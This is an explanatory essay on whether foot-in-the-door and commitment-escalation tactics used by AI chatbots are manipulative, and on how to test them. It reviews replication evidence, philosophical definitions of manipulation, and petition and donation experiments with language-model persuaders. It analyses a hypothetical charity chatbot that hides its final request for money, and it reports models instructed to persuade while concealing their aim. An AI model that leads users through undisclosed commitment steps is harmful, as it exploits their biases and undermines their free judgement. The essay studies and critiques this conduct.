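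Which participants researchers exclude matters just as much. Dissonance researchers have traditionally dropped participants who didn't write the requested arguments, and in some studies these made up about a fifth of a group. People with the strongest opinions are the most likely to refuse and the least likely to change their minds, so dropping them makes the group look easier to persuade. Counting only the people who granted the small request distorts a foot-in-the-door experiment in the same way. Vaidis and colleagues kept such participants in their main analysis and found that removing them would not have changed the conclusion.

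*To comply or not comply*, the 1975 test of a small and a large first request, has a fragile result for the small one because three people are missing from it. Thirty people received the small request, but the reported compliance rate of 51.9% is impossible with 30 people and matches 14 out of 27. Counting the other three as refusals would lower the rate to 46.7% and cut the gain over people with no earlier request by about a third, from about 19 points to about 13. The three may simply not have answered the second call, so their absence is not a sign of misconduct.

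Sleegers and colleagues found 104 earlier dissonance studies of the essay-writing kind, with an average of about 17 people per group and no preregistration. An 80% chance of detecting a typical effect in social psychology requires 86 people per group, and no earlier study had more than 70. Two meta-analyses had put the average effect at 0.81 and 0.51 standard deviations, but the large replication found essentially no effect. Foot-in-the-door's recent average of 0.44 for prosocial requests could fall similarly in a large replication.

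Most statistical methods for estimating how much missing studies have inflated an average are newer than the foot-in-the-door meta-analyses of the 1980s. No corrected average for foot-in-the-door alone seems to be available.

Nearly half of the foot-in-the-door studies in Arthur Beaman's 1983 review failed to show the effect, so the filter can't have been as strict as in the example above. The true average effect is probably smaller than the published one, but there is no good reason to assume it is zero.

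### Whether personal contact helps

Many other findings in social psychology have done badly in large replications. In *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023) discuss their review of 36 projects in which several laboratories repeated the same experiment. Four succeeded, 27 failed completely and the rest had mixed results. Only one found an effect as large as the original.

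None of the 27 complete failures involved live social interaction, but most of the successes and partial successes did. A project counted as having live interaction if an experimenter stayed with the participant and interacted throughout. The one project that matched its original effect was the only one in which participants talked to each other without a script.

Baumeister and colleagues think that people who sit alone at a computer often don't engage with the experiment. The replication projects frequently discarded 20% to 40% of their data, for instance because participants had failed attention checks. In many projects, the manipulation had no measurable effect, as when a procedure meant to make participants sad fails to do so. Such a failure provides little evidence about the original finding. Baumeister and colleagues also suspect that replicators have less reason than the original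 researchers to take care with each participant, because their article will be published whatever the result.

If findings from person-to-person experiments replicate more often, foot-in-the-door is more likely to replicate than most findings of its age, because in its classic experiments one person asks another for something. Door-in-the-face involves the same kind of personal request, and it has been replicated.

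The pattern is weak evidence, however, because at most nine of the projects involved live interaction, and those differed from the others in many other ways. Baumeister and colleagues also have a stake in the matter. Baumeister is known for ego depletion, the idea that using willpower temporarily exhausts it, which is one of the most famous findings to have failed multi-site replication. In the same article, the three argue that ego depletion is among the best-replicated findings in the field. Their explanation can also excuse almost any failure, because a critic can always suppose afterwards that the participants weren't engaged. To be useful, it has to predict in advance which replications will fail.

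The dissonance replication, published a year later, partly tests the disengagement explanation. Students came to a laboratory, where an experimenter asked them in person whether they would write the essay. This made them feel freer, but free choice still made no difference to their opinions. Disengagement is a poor explanation for this result because the students reported feeling conflicted about what they were writing, although Baumeister and colleagues could reply that the contact was brief, since the experimenter kept at a distance for the rest of the session.

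The argument also gives little reason to expect foot-in-the-door to work through a chatbot. If findings about influence replicate only with personal contact, a success on the street would be a poor guide to how someone alone at a screen will respond. Baumeister and colleagues did put interaction through a computer in a category between live contact and none, but those participants believed they were dealing with another person, whereas Ana knows she is talking to software.

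## How to tell a manipulative sequence from an honest step-by-step argument

A persuader can have an honest reason to proceed by small agreements. A mathematics teacher proves a theorem line by line and checks that the class accepts each line before writing the next. Tutorials and many counselling sessions work in much the same way. Ana's conversation with the river charity's chatbot has the same form, so we can't tell whether a sequence is manipulative by counting agreements. That depends on why the listener moves from one agreement to the next.

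### Rational persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion changes people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation changes them by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide well and for themselves.

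People often save time by giving the same answer as last time, and this usually serves them well. Suppose the chatbot tells Ana that monthly water tests cost sixty euros and that twelve donors would cover them. Those facts give her a reason to donate. If it tells her that she has just called five euros fair, it is mostly relying on her tendency to repeat her last answer. Both remarks can be true, and one message can contain both. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, and describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits while also shaming a client about their body.

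They also distinguish harm from the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. Ana might be glad of her donation a year later even though the chatbot manipulated her into it. Or an honest argument might convince her to give money she later needs for rent. Manipulation is usually considered wrong in itself, but other considerations can outweigh that. For example, few people would object to someone who gets a drunk driver to sit down, then to hand over the keys "for a minute", and then to take a taxi.

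Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, build on these definitions and add that rational persuasion has transparent goals. This matters for sequences of requests because a chatbot could give Ana a sound reason at every step without telling her that it was working towards a donation. That seems to be rational persuasion under the 2024 definition, but it does not meet the 2026 one.

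The definitions also differ on whether failed attempts count, which matters here because a series of verbal agreements may have little effect on most people. The 2024 definition covers only messages that are likely to convince, so a tactic that never works might not qualify. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always harms the process, whether or not the listener changes their mind. Their view is better for judging a chatbot's conduct, because an operator shouldn't get credit for choosing a tactic that happens to fail.

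### What the persuader intends

The philosopher Robert Noggle's influential account of manipulation depends on the persuader's own standards. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), he imagines that Irving has failed to get Tonya to do something by giving her reasons, and is unwilling to force her. Irving might instead charm her, make her feel guilty or exaggerate the advantages. On Noggle's account, such tactics are manipulative when Irving is trying to give Tonya a belief, desire or emotion that falls short of his own standards, such as guilt that he knows she has no reason to feel. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls this account "influencer-centered" because it defines manipulation by the influencer's intentions.

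On this account, someone making a sequence of requests is manipulative if they treat an earlier yes as binding while believing that it isn't. Suppose Ana has signed a petition, and a fundraiser tells her that stopping now would let the river down. If the fundraiser knows that signing creates no obligation, he is manipulating her. A fundraiser who sincerely believes that people who sign owe a donation could say the same thing without manipulating Ana, although she would be just as badly misled.

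Requiring intention is awkward for language models. If an operator wrote the instruction to use the tactic, the operator's intentions can settle whether the sequence is manipulative. But if a model picked up the tactic because training rewarded donations, perhaps nobody intended anything by it, and whether the model itself has intentions is disputed. The 2024 definition is easier to apply to such a model because it refers to messages and their likely effects, not intention.

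Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* argues that it essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. If so, a chatbot that was fully open about what it was doing couldn't be manipulating Ana. But the publisher's summary of Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) lists nagging and emotional blackmail as ordinary examples, and nagging is done openly. Telling the listener about the final request therefore removes one common fault, but others can remain.

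### Four questions about a sequence

These accounts suggest four questions that a reviewer can ask about any series of small agreements:

1. Did the persuader disclose the final request at the start?
2. Does each step give a reason for the next, or only a prior "yes"?
3. Can the listener withdraw an earlier agreement without cost?
4. Would the listener agree if they saw the whole sequence at once?

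Because an honest persuader's goals must be transparent, it has to disclose the request it is leading up to. If Ana knows from the start that the chatbot will ask her for money, she can judge each question by where it leads, or say at once that she doesn't want to donate. The chatbot can simply say "I'm going to ask you for a monthly donation" without describing every step.

A reviewer can check for reasons by deleting the listener's earlier answers and seeing whether the next step still has any support. "The tests cost money, so the charity needs donors" is as good an argument after the deletion as before, but "You signed, so you'll surely want to give" loses its only support. When a teacher takes a class through a proof, the students' agreement only shows that they are following, because each line supports the next whether or not anyone has agreed to it.

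People need to be able to take back an earlier answer, because they can't reflect freely if changing their minds has unpleasant consequences. When a student objects to the third line of a proof, everyone goes back to that line. In a chat, the usual deterrent to going back is embarrassment, as when the persuader replies, "But you told me you cared about rivers." A tester can check for this by retracting an answer halfway through and seeing how the chatbot responds.

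The last question concerns the listener, so researchers can't answer it from a transcript alone. If Ana would refuse after reading a summary of the whole conversation in advance, her agreement depended on the order and pace of the requests. Researchers could test this by showing such a summary to a second group before the final request. They would have to give people time to absorb it, since a student may reject a proof shown all at once simply because it is too much to take in.

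Ana's conversation does badly on disclosure because the chatbot doesn't mention money until its fourth request. The last step also gives her too little reason to donate. She agreed that five euros would be a fair contribution from someone who wants the tests, but that opinion about donors in general doesn't explain why she should be one. The transcript doesn't show what would have happened if she had taken back something she'd agreed to.

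The charity could fix most of this by having the chatbot open with "We're looking for people to give five euros a month for water tests. May I explain why?" The chatbot could then ask almost the same questions. Some visitors would leave immediately, so a persuader rewarded for results has an incentive to omit this opening.

Some failures matter more than others, so counting them isn't enough. An undisclosed goal is weak evidence of manipulation by itself, because teachers and interviewers often have good reasons for not saying where a question leads. The clearest sign of manipulation in a transcript is a hidden final request combined with steps that are supported only by earlier agreement.

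### How small doubts add up

A sequence can give a reason at every step and still mislead, because small doubts accumulate. Suppose the chatbot argues that Ana's donation will keep swimmers from falling ill. The argument has ten steps: the water is sometimes unsafe, monthly tests would reveal it, the charity would publish the results promptly, swimmers would read them, and so on. Ana considers each step 95% likely, given that the earlier ones are true. The probability that all ten are true is

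0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 (ten times) = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

But the chatbot asks "Do you agree?" after each step. Ana is 95% sure of the first, so she says yes, which is the closer of the two answers. The next question starts with "Since the water is sometimes unsafe", which leaves out her 5% doubt. By the last step, she has treated nine likely claims as certain and doubts only the tenth. She ends up about 95% confident in the argument, even though her own estimates imply a 60% chance that all ten claims are true.

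| Number of steps | Whole chain, if each step is 99% likely | If each is 95% likely | If each is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 12% |

A listener who treats every accepted step as settled keeps the level of confidence shown in the top row, however long the chain is. If each step is 95% likely to be true, a chain of fourteen or more steps is more likely than not to contain a false one. For a ten-step chain to be 95% likely to hold, each step would have to be about 99.5% likely.

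The calculation works even if the doubts aren't independent, because each probability already assumes that the earlier steps are true. If the conclusion follows from the ten steps, Ana should consider it at least 60% likely. The probability could be higher, because the donation might protect swimmers in some way that the argument left out.

Proofs avoid the problem because each line follows with certainty from what came before, so doubt doesn't build up over many steps. In a programming tutorial, learners can run the code after each step, which removes most of their doubt before they continue. A persuader with less certain steps can still be honest by acknowledging the combined uncertainty: "All ten of these have to be true, so I'm only moderately confident."

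El-Sayed and colleagues say that arguments in language the audience can't understand are manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. Something similar seems true of a chain of arguments that the persuader knows is too long for the listener to follow.

Ana may also find the conclusion hard to believe, which gives her a reason to doubt one of the steps. A persuader who replies that she has "already agreed" assumes that the steps are right and her judgement of the conclusion is wrong, but her judgement could equally be right and one of the steps wrong.

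### Chains of preferences

A persuader can also build a chain from the listener's preferences, arguing that a listener who prefers B to A and C to B therefore prefers C to A. Uncertainty adds up here in the same way. If the persuader is 95% sure of each of ten comparisons, given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. The inference can fail even when every comparison is right, because someone can prefer B to A and C to B without preferring C to A.

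A sequence of offers can mislead someone when each step adds a cost too small to notice. Suppose Ana is willing to give five euros a month and doesn't notice differences of less than two euros. The chatbot offers her a sticker for giving six, then a badge for giving seven, and so on up to fifteen. Each time, she notices the gift but not the extra euro, so she really does prefer the new offer to the previous one. After ten steps, she is paying ten euros more, a difference she would notice. She may well prefer giving the original five euros to giving fifteen and getting ten trinkets.

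Another cause is that different comparisons can depend on different factors. Suppose Ana can help the river in three ways and always prefers the option that is better on two of the three points below.

| Option | Cost | Help to the river | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Share the charity's posts | Nothing | Little | Some |
| B: Give five euros a month | Highest | Some | Least |
| C: Collect water samples | A bus fare | Most | Most |

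A user prefers giving money to sharing posts, because it helps more and takes less effort. She prefers collecting samples to giving money, because it helps more and costs less. But she prefers sharing posts to collecting samples, because it costs less and takes less effort. The chatbot might wrongly conclude from her first two preferences that she would rather collect samples than share posts.

Ana's preferences go round in a circle, which many decision theorists would call irrational. If they are right, she should change at least one of her three preferences, but that doesn't settle which one. A persuader who holds her to the first two has made that choice for her. At least in a short conversation, this is easy to fix by showing her the first and last options side by side and asking which she prefers.

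### Hard cases

Socratic questioning can be honest even though it resembles a yes-set and usually conceals the answer. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy how to draw a square with twice the area of another. The boy suggests doubling the sides, sees that this gives four times the area, and takes it back. After another failed attempt, he agrees that a square drawn on the original square's diagonal is the right size. Socrates states the problem at the start, the boy can withdraw his answers, and he can see the reason for each step in the drawing. Hiding the solution does no harm here because the boy can check it once he sees it.

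Socratic questions about politics or ethics are harder to check. In Plato's *Republic*, Adeimantus complains that people inexperienced at this kind of discussion are led astray a little by each question, until the small errors add up to a large one. This is essentially the same problem as in the ten-step calculation above. The questioner can address it by letting people return to any step and by treating their disbelief at the end as an objection.

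Motivational interviewing is a counselling style that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed, initially for people with drinking problems. The counsellor asks open questions and repeats back the client's own reasons for changing. A client who has come for help with drinking knows the goal and supplies the reasons, and a good counsellor accepts second thoughts without reproach. The selection is doubtful, though, because a counsellor who repeats only the reasons for change gives the client a one-sided summary of what they said. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the features that can make a model manipulative.

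The setting also matters. If the river charity's chatbot asked Ana in the same gentle style why clean rivers mattered to her, it would be using a counselling technique on someone who had only asked about swimming. The dissonance replication suggests that giving her own reasons might persuade her more than a string of yeses would, so disclosure matters at least as much here as in an ordinary yes-set.

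Asking to be held to a pledge is almost the reverse of Ana's case. Suppose Ben tells a chatbot that he wants to stop smoking and asks it to remind him of his promise whenever he tries to make an exception. On a bad evening, the chatbot replies, "You said you'd stop." It gives no reason except his earlier promise, and it deliberately makes backing out uncomfortable. But Ben knew the whole arrangement in advance and wanted it. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that people willingly seek persuasion from coaching and weight-management services.

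Pressure from an earlier agreement can be acceptable when the listener chose that pressure beforehand. The chatbot may resist a single lapse, but Ben should be able to end the arrangement altogether. The chatbot should also use his promise only for the purpose he gave. Using it to sell him a premium subscription would be manipulative.

A free trial starts with a small commitment and ends with a payment. It can be honest, because using a product helps people judge whether to buy it. An honest seller states the later price before the customer signs up and makes cancelling as easy as joining. A seller who hides the renewal fails on disclosure, and one who makes customers phone during office hours to cancel fails on withdrawal. If the seller raises the price after the customer has agreed, the trial has become a low-ball tactic.

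Some trials also make money from people who forget to cancel. These customers pay because payment is the default, not because of an earlier commitment. The practice may still be unfair, but it isn't foot-in-the-door.

### How published lists classify the tactic

Researchers who study manipulative models usually work from a list of tactics, and these lists differ in how they classify foot-in-the-door. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) use 42 strategies in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, based on an earlier list by Zeng and colleagues. They class 31 as "aligned", meaning acceptable, including foot-in-the-door, door-in-the-face and getting someone to make a public commitment. The other 11, classed as "misaligned", distort information or coerce the listener.

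*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersuSafety, a test with 15 unethical strategies that do not include foot-in-the-door. The closest entries describe tactics that may accompany it. "Bait and Switch" means attracting people with one offer and then moving them to another, often more expensive one, which is closer to a low-ball. "Playing on Identity" could cover a persuader who tells Ana that a real friend of the river would donate.

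| List | What it contains | Foot-in-the-door | Closest entries counted as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 42 strategies, 11 of them misaligned | Aligned | Creating Dependency, Procedural Manipulation |
| Liu and colleagues | 15 unethical strategies | Absent | Bait and Switch, Playing on Identity |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Six mechanisms of persuasion, with features of models that contribute to each | Absent | Flattery, anchoring |
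| Akbulut and colleagues | Eight manipulative cues | Absent | Appeals to guilt |

A tactic that is missing from a list of harmful tactics may still be harmful. Liu and colleagues note that models may use tactics outside their 15 categories, and El-Sayed and colleagues describe their list as a starting point.

The argument for calling foot-in-the-door "aligned" is that it requires no lie or threat. Each request is open, and the listener can refuse any of them. A doctor who suggests a ten-minute walk before recommending a full exercise programme is using the tactic, and hardly anyone would object. The label also suits the experiments by Wei and colleagues, in which a model acting as prosecutor argues from a fixed set of evidence. The obvious danger there is that the model will fabricate evidence, and small requests play little part.

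However, any distinctive effect the tactic has comes from something other than reasons. The patient learns from the doctor's ten-minute walk that exercise is manageable, which is a reason to do more, but Ana learns nothing from signing about whether she can afford five euros a month. The tactic also often depends on the listener not knowing what comes next, which conflicts with the requirement that goals be transparent.

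The aligned category is also very broad. Wei and colleagues include time pressure and appeals to guilt and fear in it, whereas Akbulut and colleagues classify false urgency and appeals to guilt and fear as manipulative. The difference over urgency is a matter of definition, since a deadline can be real or invented, but the two groups classify appeals to guilt and fear in opposite ways.

Neither label fits every case of foot-in-the-door. Wei and colleagues define it as "Starting with a small request to pave the way for a larger one", which describes the doctor and the river charity equally well. Recording the tactic under a neutral label and answering the four questions for each conversation would be more informative.

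The choice of list affects both training and review. If a developer penalises a model in training only for the 11 misaligned strategies, the penalty does not discourage foot-in-the-door. If a reviewer scores Ana's conversation against the 15 unethical strategies, a low score may mean only that the reviewer wasn't checking for the tactic.

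## How to test whether a model's commitment steps change what people do

In the largest experiment to give language models a commitment tactic, people signed a petition far more often after talking to one. The experiment doesn't show that the tactic caused the increase, because models with quite different instructions did nearly as well. Testing the tactic requires a comparison group that has a similar conversation without the small agreements.

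### The petition experiments

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, some of whom took part in both. The researchers paid people to chat with a model and randomly assigned each person one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear war, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. Participants rated their support for the petition before and after the conversation, then had the chance to sign it. Signing meant entering a name and email address and agreeing to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted a signature only if the person completed every step.

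About a fifth of the participants were in a control group and chatted with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling or antibiotics, before getting the same chance to sign. The others talked to models instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that intention. Conversations averaged 4.9 turns and seven minutes.

The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants and used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the instructions to the model were to provide information or to follow a persuasion prompt drawn at random from a pool of 200. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points compared with the control group.

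The second experiment, in March 2026, compared eight persuasion strategies, with about 1,000 people for each and 2,000 in the control group. It used GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one strategy, commitment escalation, the model was instructed to seek increasingly strong verbal commitments from the participant, starting with shared values, then what the participant intends to do, and finally a pledge, so that signing seems the consistent thing to do. With the petition to protect trees, for example, a model could ask whether the participant cares about old woodland, then whether they would speak up for it, and finally whether they promise to sign.

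| Strategy | What the model tries to do | Gain in signing over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among all the other strategies | 23.7 points |
| Implementation intentions | Get the participant to plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to intentions to a pledge | 20.6 points |
| Issue information | Give facts and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 points |

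The remaining strategies were emotional appeals, anticipated regret, evidence that individual actions make a difference, and telling participants that they are the sort of person who acts on their values. All four scored between issue information and commitment escalation. The average gain across the eight strategies was 19.7 points.

This gain is larger than the one in the first experiment, but the psychological strategies can't account for all of the difference, because the effect of the issue-information instruction, which appeared in both experiments, also rose, from about 12 points to 16.2. Newer models or different petitions may explain part of the increase.

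### How much the steps could have added

We can't tell from the 20.6-point gain how much the intermediate agreements contributed, because the two groups' conversations also differed in other ways. People in the commitment group heard about the petition, probably heard some arguments for it, and spent several minutes with a persuader who wanted their signature, while the control group chatted about antibiotics.

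Comparing the strategies with each other is a closer test. Commitment escalation beat issue information by 4.4 points. With about 1,000 people in each group, the 95% margin of error for that difference is up to about 4.4 points, so the true advantage could be anywhere from zero to about 9 points. This comparison is also the one most favorable to commitment escalation, because issue information produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies.

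The average gain of 19.7 points allows a fairer comparison. If the groups were the same size, the six other single strategies averaged about 18.9 points, so commitment escalation was only 1.7 points ahead. The interval for this difference is roughly −1.6 to 5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the eight strategies differed by more than chance would explain, but this doesn't show that commitment escalation was better than the rest.

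Even if commitment escalation clearly outperformed the other strategies, the result would be hard to interpret, because a model instructed to give information can still ask "Does that worry you?" after each fact and collect a series of small agreements. The combined strategy also let models use commitment escalation, but how often they chose it is a separate question about propensity.

The survey may also have weakened the comparison by asking everyone, including the control group, to rate their support for the petition before they could sign it. Stating a position is a small commitment. If it makes people more likely to sign, it would have raised the signing rate in every group, leaving less room for the model's steps to raise it further.

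Dropout is a smaller concern. Of the 10,317 people assigned to a group in the second experiment, 301 (2.9%) didn't finish, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. That loss is too small to explain a 20-point gain, though it could affect a two-point difference. The researchers found no sign that some strategies lost more people than others, so dropout probably had little effect here.

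### What the participants felt

After participants had decided whether to sign, Hackenburg and colleagues asked them how strongly they had experienced the state of mind each strategy was meant to create. Each group generally gave its highest ratings to the state its own strategy targeted. This suggests that the models followed their instructions and that the commitment group felt committed.

The commitment ratings came after people signed, so they don't show that feeling committed made people sign. On the self-perception account, signing could itself have produced the feeling.

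A second experiment shows that such ratings reveal little about the tactic a persuader used. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers could get people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model's instructions specified a single strategy, giving concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. People gave an average of 14.7 pence more after talking to the model than after talking to a canvasser.

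Listeners also rated Claude 12.6 points higher than the canvassers on commitment escalation, although its instructions specified a different strategy. The gap on that strategy was smaller, at 10.3 points. Claude may have used commitment steps anyway. But listeners rated it higher on all 14 questions about how it had persuaded them, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention that people who feel convinced may give high marks for everything.

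The eight strategies in the petition experiment raised support for the petition by between 0.02 and 0.25 standard deviations, with an average of 0.15. Hackenburg and colleagues report that issue information was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting signatures. Commitment escalation therefore changed attitudes less than issue information did, and got more people to sign. This fits the idea that people sign to stay consistent with what they have said, but it would also happen if talking about signing simply gets more signatures than talking about facts.

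The researchers found no correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing, but they compared only eight strategies. The correlation was 0.18, with a 95% interval from about −0.60 to 0.79. Because that interval includes strong relationships in either direction, the result doesn't show that changing minds and prompting action are unrelated.

Hackenburg and colleagues also looked separately at people who had supported the petition before the conversation. The effect on signing was concentrated among these supporters, and the effect on attitudes among everyone else. The models seem to have got signatures mainly by prompting people to act on views they already held.

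A commitment ladder suits supporters well because they can sincerely say yes to the first few questions. But the finding pools all the strategies, including those with no ladder. Someone who already wants more protection for trees may need only a reminder and a convenient way to sign, in which case a direct request would work as well as a five-step sequence.

### Persuaders with foot-in-the-door built in

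Some researchers give a persuader a list of tactics and let it choose one for each message. The list often comes from *Persuasion for Good* (2019), a collection of conversations about donating to charity. Its ten strategy labels include foot-in-the-door.

Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, expanded the ten strategies to 31, adding door-in-the-face and others. They had GPT-4o play both the persuader, who sought donations, and the listener in 300 simulated conversations. A conversation counted as a success if another model judged that the listener intended to donate within ten turns.

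| Persuader's instructions | Messages using foot-in-the-door | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No list of strategies | Not recorded | 55.3% |
| Ten strategies, names only | 22.1% | 76.0% |
| Ten strategies, with descriptions | 14.4% | 70.7% |
| 31 strategies, names only | 24.1% | 83.0% |
| 31 strategies, with descriptions | 24.1% | 83.3% |

The persuaders that used foot-in-the-door more often also succeeded more often, but they differed in many other ways. Extending the list of strategy names from 10 to 31 raised the success rate by 7 points, but raised the share of messages using foot-in-the-door by only 2 points. The other strategies on the longer list could easily explain the improvement.

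The scoring also makes this a poor test of foot-in-the-door. Each conversation ended as soon as the listener intended to donate, and a donation of $1 counted as much as one of $100. A persuader that got a listener to agree to $1 therefore succeeded before it could ask for more. Nozue and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated strategies one turn at a time and didn't test sequences. They also point out that asking willing donors for a small amount may lose a larger donation.

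Relying on simulated listeners is another weakness, because they can't measure how well the tactic works on people. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) uses the four groups from Freedman and Fraser's telephone experiment as a benchmark for such listeners. Even a close match would be weak evidence that they respond to requests as people do, because the original percentages appear in many textbooks and a language model may have learned them. Simulated listeners are still useful for finding faults in a script before people see it.

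In one randomised online experiment, a customer-service chatbot used foot-in-the-door on people, and the tactic made them more likely to agree to give feedback on the service. This suggests the tactic can work in a chat, although giving feedback is a much smaller commitment than a monthly donation.

### Three groups that would isolate the steps

A better experiment would randomly assign listeners to three groups and make the same final request to all of them. For the river charity, the groups could look like this:

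| Group | What the chatbot does before the final request |
|---|---|
| Direct request | Nothing. It asks for five euros a month in its first message |
| Plain conversation | Explains why the tests matter and asks questions that don't call for agreement |
| Commitment escalation | Gives the same explanation over the same number of turns, but asks for a small agreement at each step |

The difference between the commitment-escalation and plain-conversation groups is the effect of the steps, and the difference between the plain-conversation and direct-request groups is the effect of having a conversation at all. Suppose 30% of people donate after the direct request, 38% after the plain conversation and 40% after commitment escalation. The full sequence has raised the donation rate by 10 percentage points, 8 from the conversation and 2 from the steps.

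Without the middle group, the researchers might credit the tactic with all 10 points. They could even conclude that the steps helped when they did the opposite. If the plain conversation had produced 44%, adding the steps would have lowered the rate by 4 points, but the full sequence would still have beaten the direct request by 10.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A charity choosing between a chatbot and a donation button needs to know how much more the chatbot raises in total. A regulator deciding whether to restrict commitment escalation needs to know how much the steps add to a plain conversation, because the chatbot could still hold that conversation if the steps were banned.

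The two conversations have to match closely in everything except the agreements the model asks for. Researchers can give the model the same list of facts in both groups and have the software insert the final request word for word. The conversation without commitment steps should also include questions, because answering questions may increase people's interest. "Where do you usually swim?" would work, but "Don't you think somebody should test the water?" would not, because it asks for agreement.

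A test also needs to account for message length. In the comparison with expert persuaders, models normally wrote 294 words per message. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted some of them to roughly the length and speed of a human debater, about 55 words per message, their effect on attitudes fell by 4.2 percentage points. A difference of that size between two groups could easily be mistaken for the effect of a tactic.

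The models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers corrected the target every day using this formula:

new target = (desired average − share collected × average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

Suppose the desired average is 51 words, and the first 40% of conversations have averaged 60. The new target for the remaining conversations is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring the overall average to 51. The same method could give the plain and commitment conversations equal averages, although the software would have to control the number of turns separately.

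Researchers should then read a sample of transcripts to check that the commitment group received the steps and the plain group didn't. Conversations that didn't match their assigned group should stay in the main comparison, as should those where the listener refused a small request.

Researchers should also measure participants' prior support well before the conversation, perhaps in an unrelated survey a week earlier, so that rating their support doesn't act as a first commitment. In the petition experiments, most of the effect on signing was among supporters, so it makes sense to randomise supporters and non-supporters separately and plan in advance to report both results.

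Finally, at least one version of the experiment should run on a real website, where nobody pays visitors to stay. Every extra question gives them a chance to leave. If 5% of the remaining visitors leave at each of five steps, about 77% reach the final request. If 40% of all visitors would agree to a direct request, about 52% of those who remain would have to agree for the sequence to do as well. Paid participants mostly finish, so the petition experiments can't show how large this loss would be.

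### How many people the experiment needs

The effect of the steps could be small, so each group has to be large. The number of people needed per group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of the plain group that grants the final request, and p₂ is the same share for the commitment group. The 7.85 comes from using the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power).

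Suppose the true rates are 50% and 55%. The expression in square brackets is 0.25 + 0.2475 = 0.4975, and the squared difference is 0.05² = 0.0025. The test therefore needs about 1,560 people per group, or 4,680 across all three.

| True gain from the steps | People per group if 50% agree without them | People per group if 10% agree without them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 380 | 200 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 680 |
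| 3 points | 4,350 | 1,770 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 3,840 |

With 1,000 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect a gain of roughly 6 percentage points or more when about half of people agree. The petition experiment had about that many people for each strategy, and its best and worst strategies differed by only 7.5 points. That was enough people to show that each strategy beat an unrelated chat, but too few to rank most of the strategies against each other.

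These numbers are for one comparison between two groups. If the researchers also compare the plain conversation with the direct request, and correct for making two comparisons, they need about 1,890 people per group to detect the 5-point difference.

Finding no difference also doesn't rule out a small effect. If 1,560 people per group agree at identical rates of about 50%, the 95% interval for the difference still runs from −3.5 to 3.5 percentage points. An effect of 3 points would bring a charity 3,000 extra donors for every 100,000 conversations. Researchers should therefore decide before the experiment what size of effect would be too small to matter.

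### A delayed follow-up

Some of the effect may disappear after the conversation ends. About four and a half months after the Save the Children conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the listeners back, gave them another £1 and let them decide again how much to donate. The original effects of the model and the canvassers were no longer detectable. The model's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence on the day of the conversations to 1.4 pence (95% interval −2.2 to 5.0).

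A follow-up to the three-group experiment could test why the steps work. Two weeks after the conversation, a different organisation could ask everyone for a different favour, such as an hour of volunteering. The commitment group should agree more often than the other groups if the steps changed their self-image, but not if they only wanted to stay consistent in front of the chatbot.

Some people won't return for a follow-up, so the researchers have to recruit more at the start. If 60% return, they need about 2,600 people per group to have 1,560 at the follow-up. They should also check whether the groups return at different rates, because people who felt pressured may be less willing to come back.

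For monthly donations, researchers can follow up using the charity's payment records instead of another survey. Suppose 40 of 100 people agree to donate after commitment escalation and 12 of them cancel within three months, while 38 of 100 agree after the plain conversation and 6 cancel. The commitment escalation group has 2 more donors on the first day but 4 fewer after three months.

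## How to check whether models use the tactic unasked

Even operators who never tell a chatbot to use the foot-in-the-door tactic need to know whether it does. The petition experiments don't show this, because all of their persuaders had instructions or suggestions about how to persuade. A model uses the tactic spontaneously if it makes small requests on the way to a larger one when it has a persuasive goal but no instructions about tactics.

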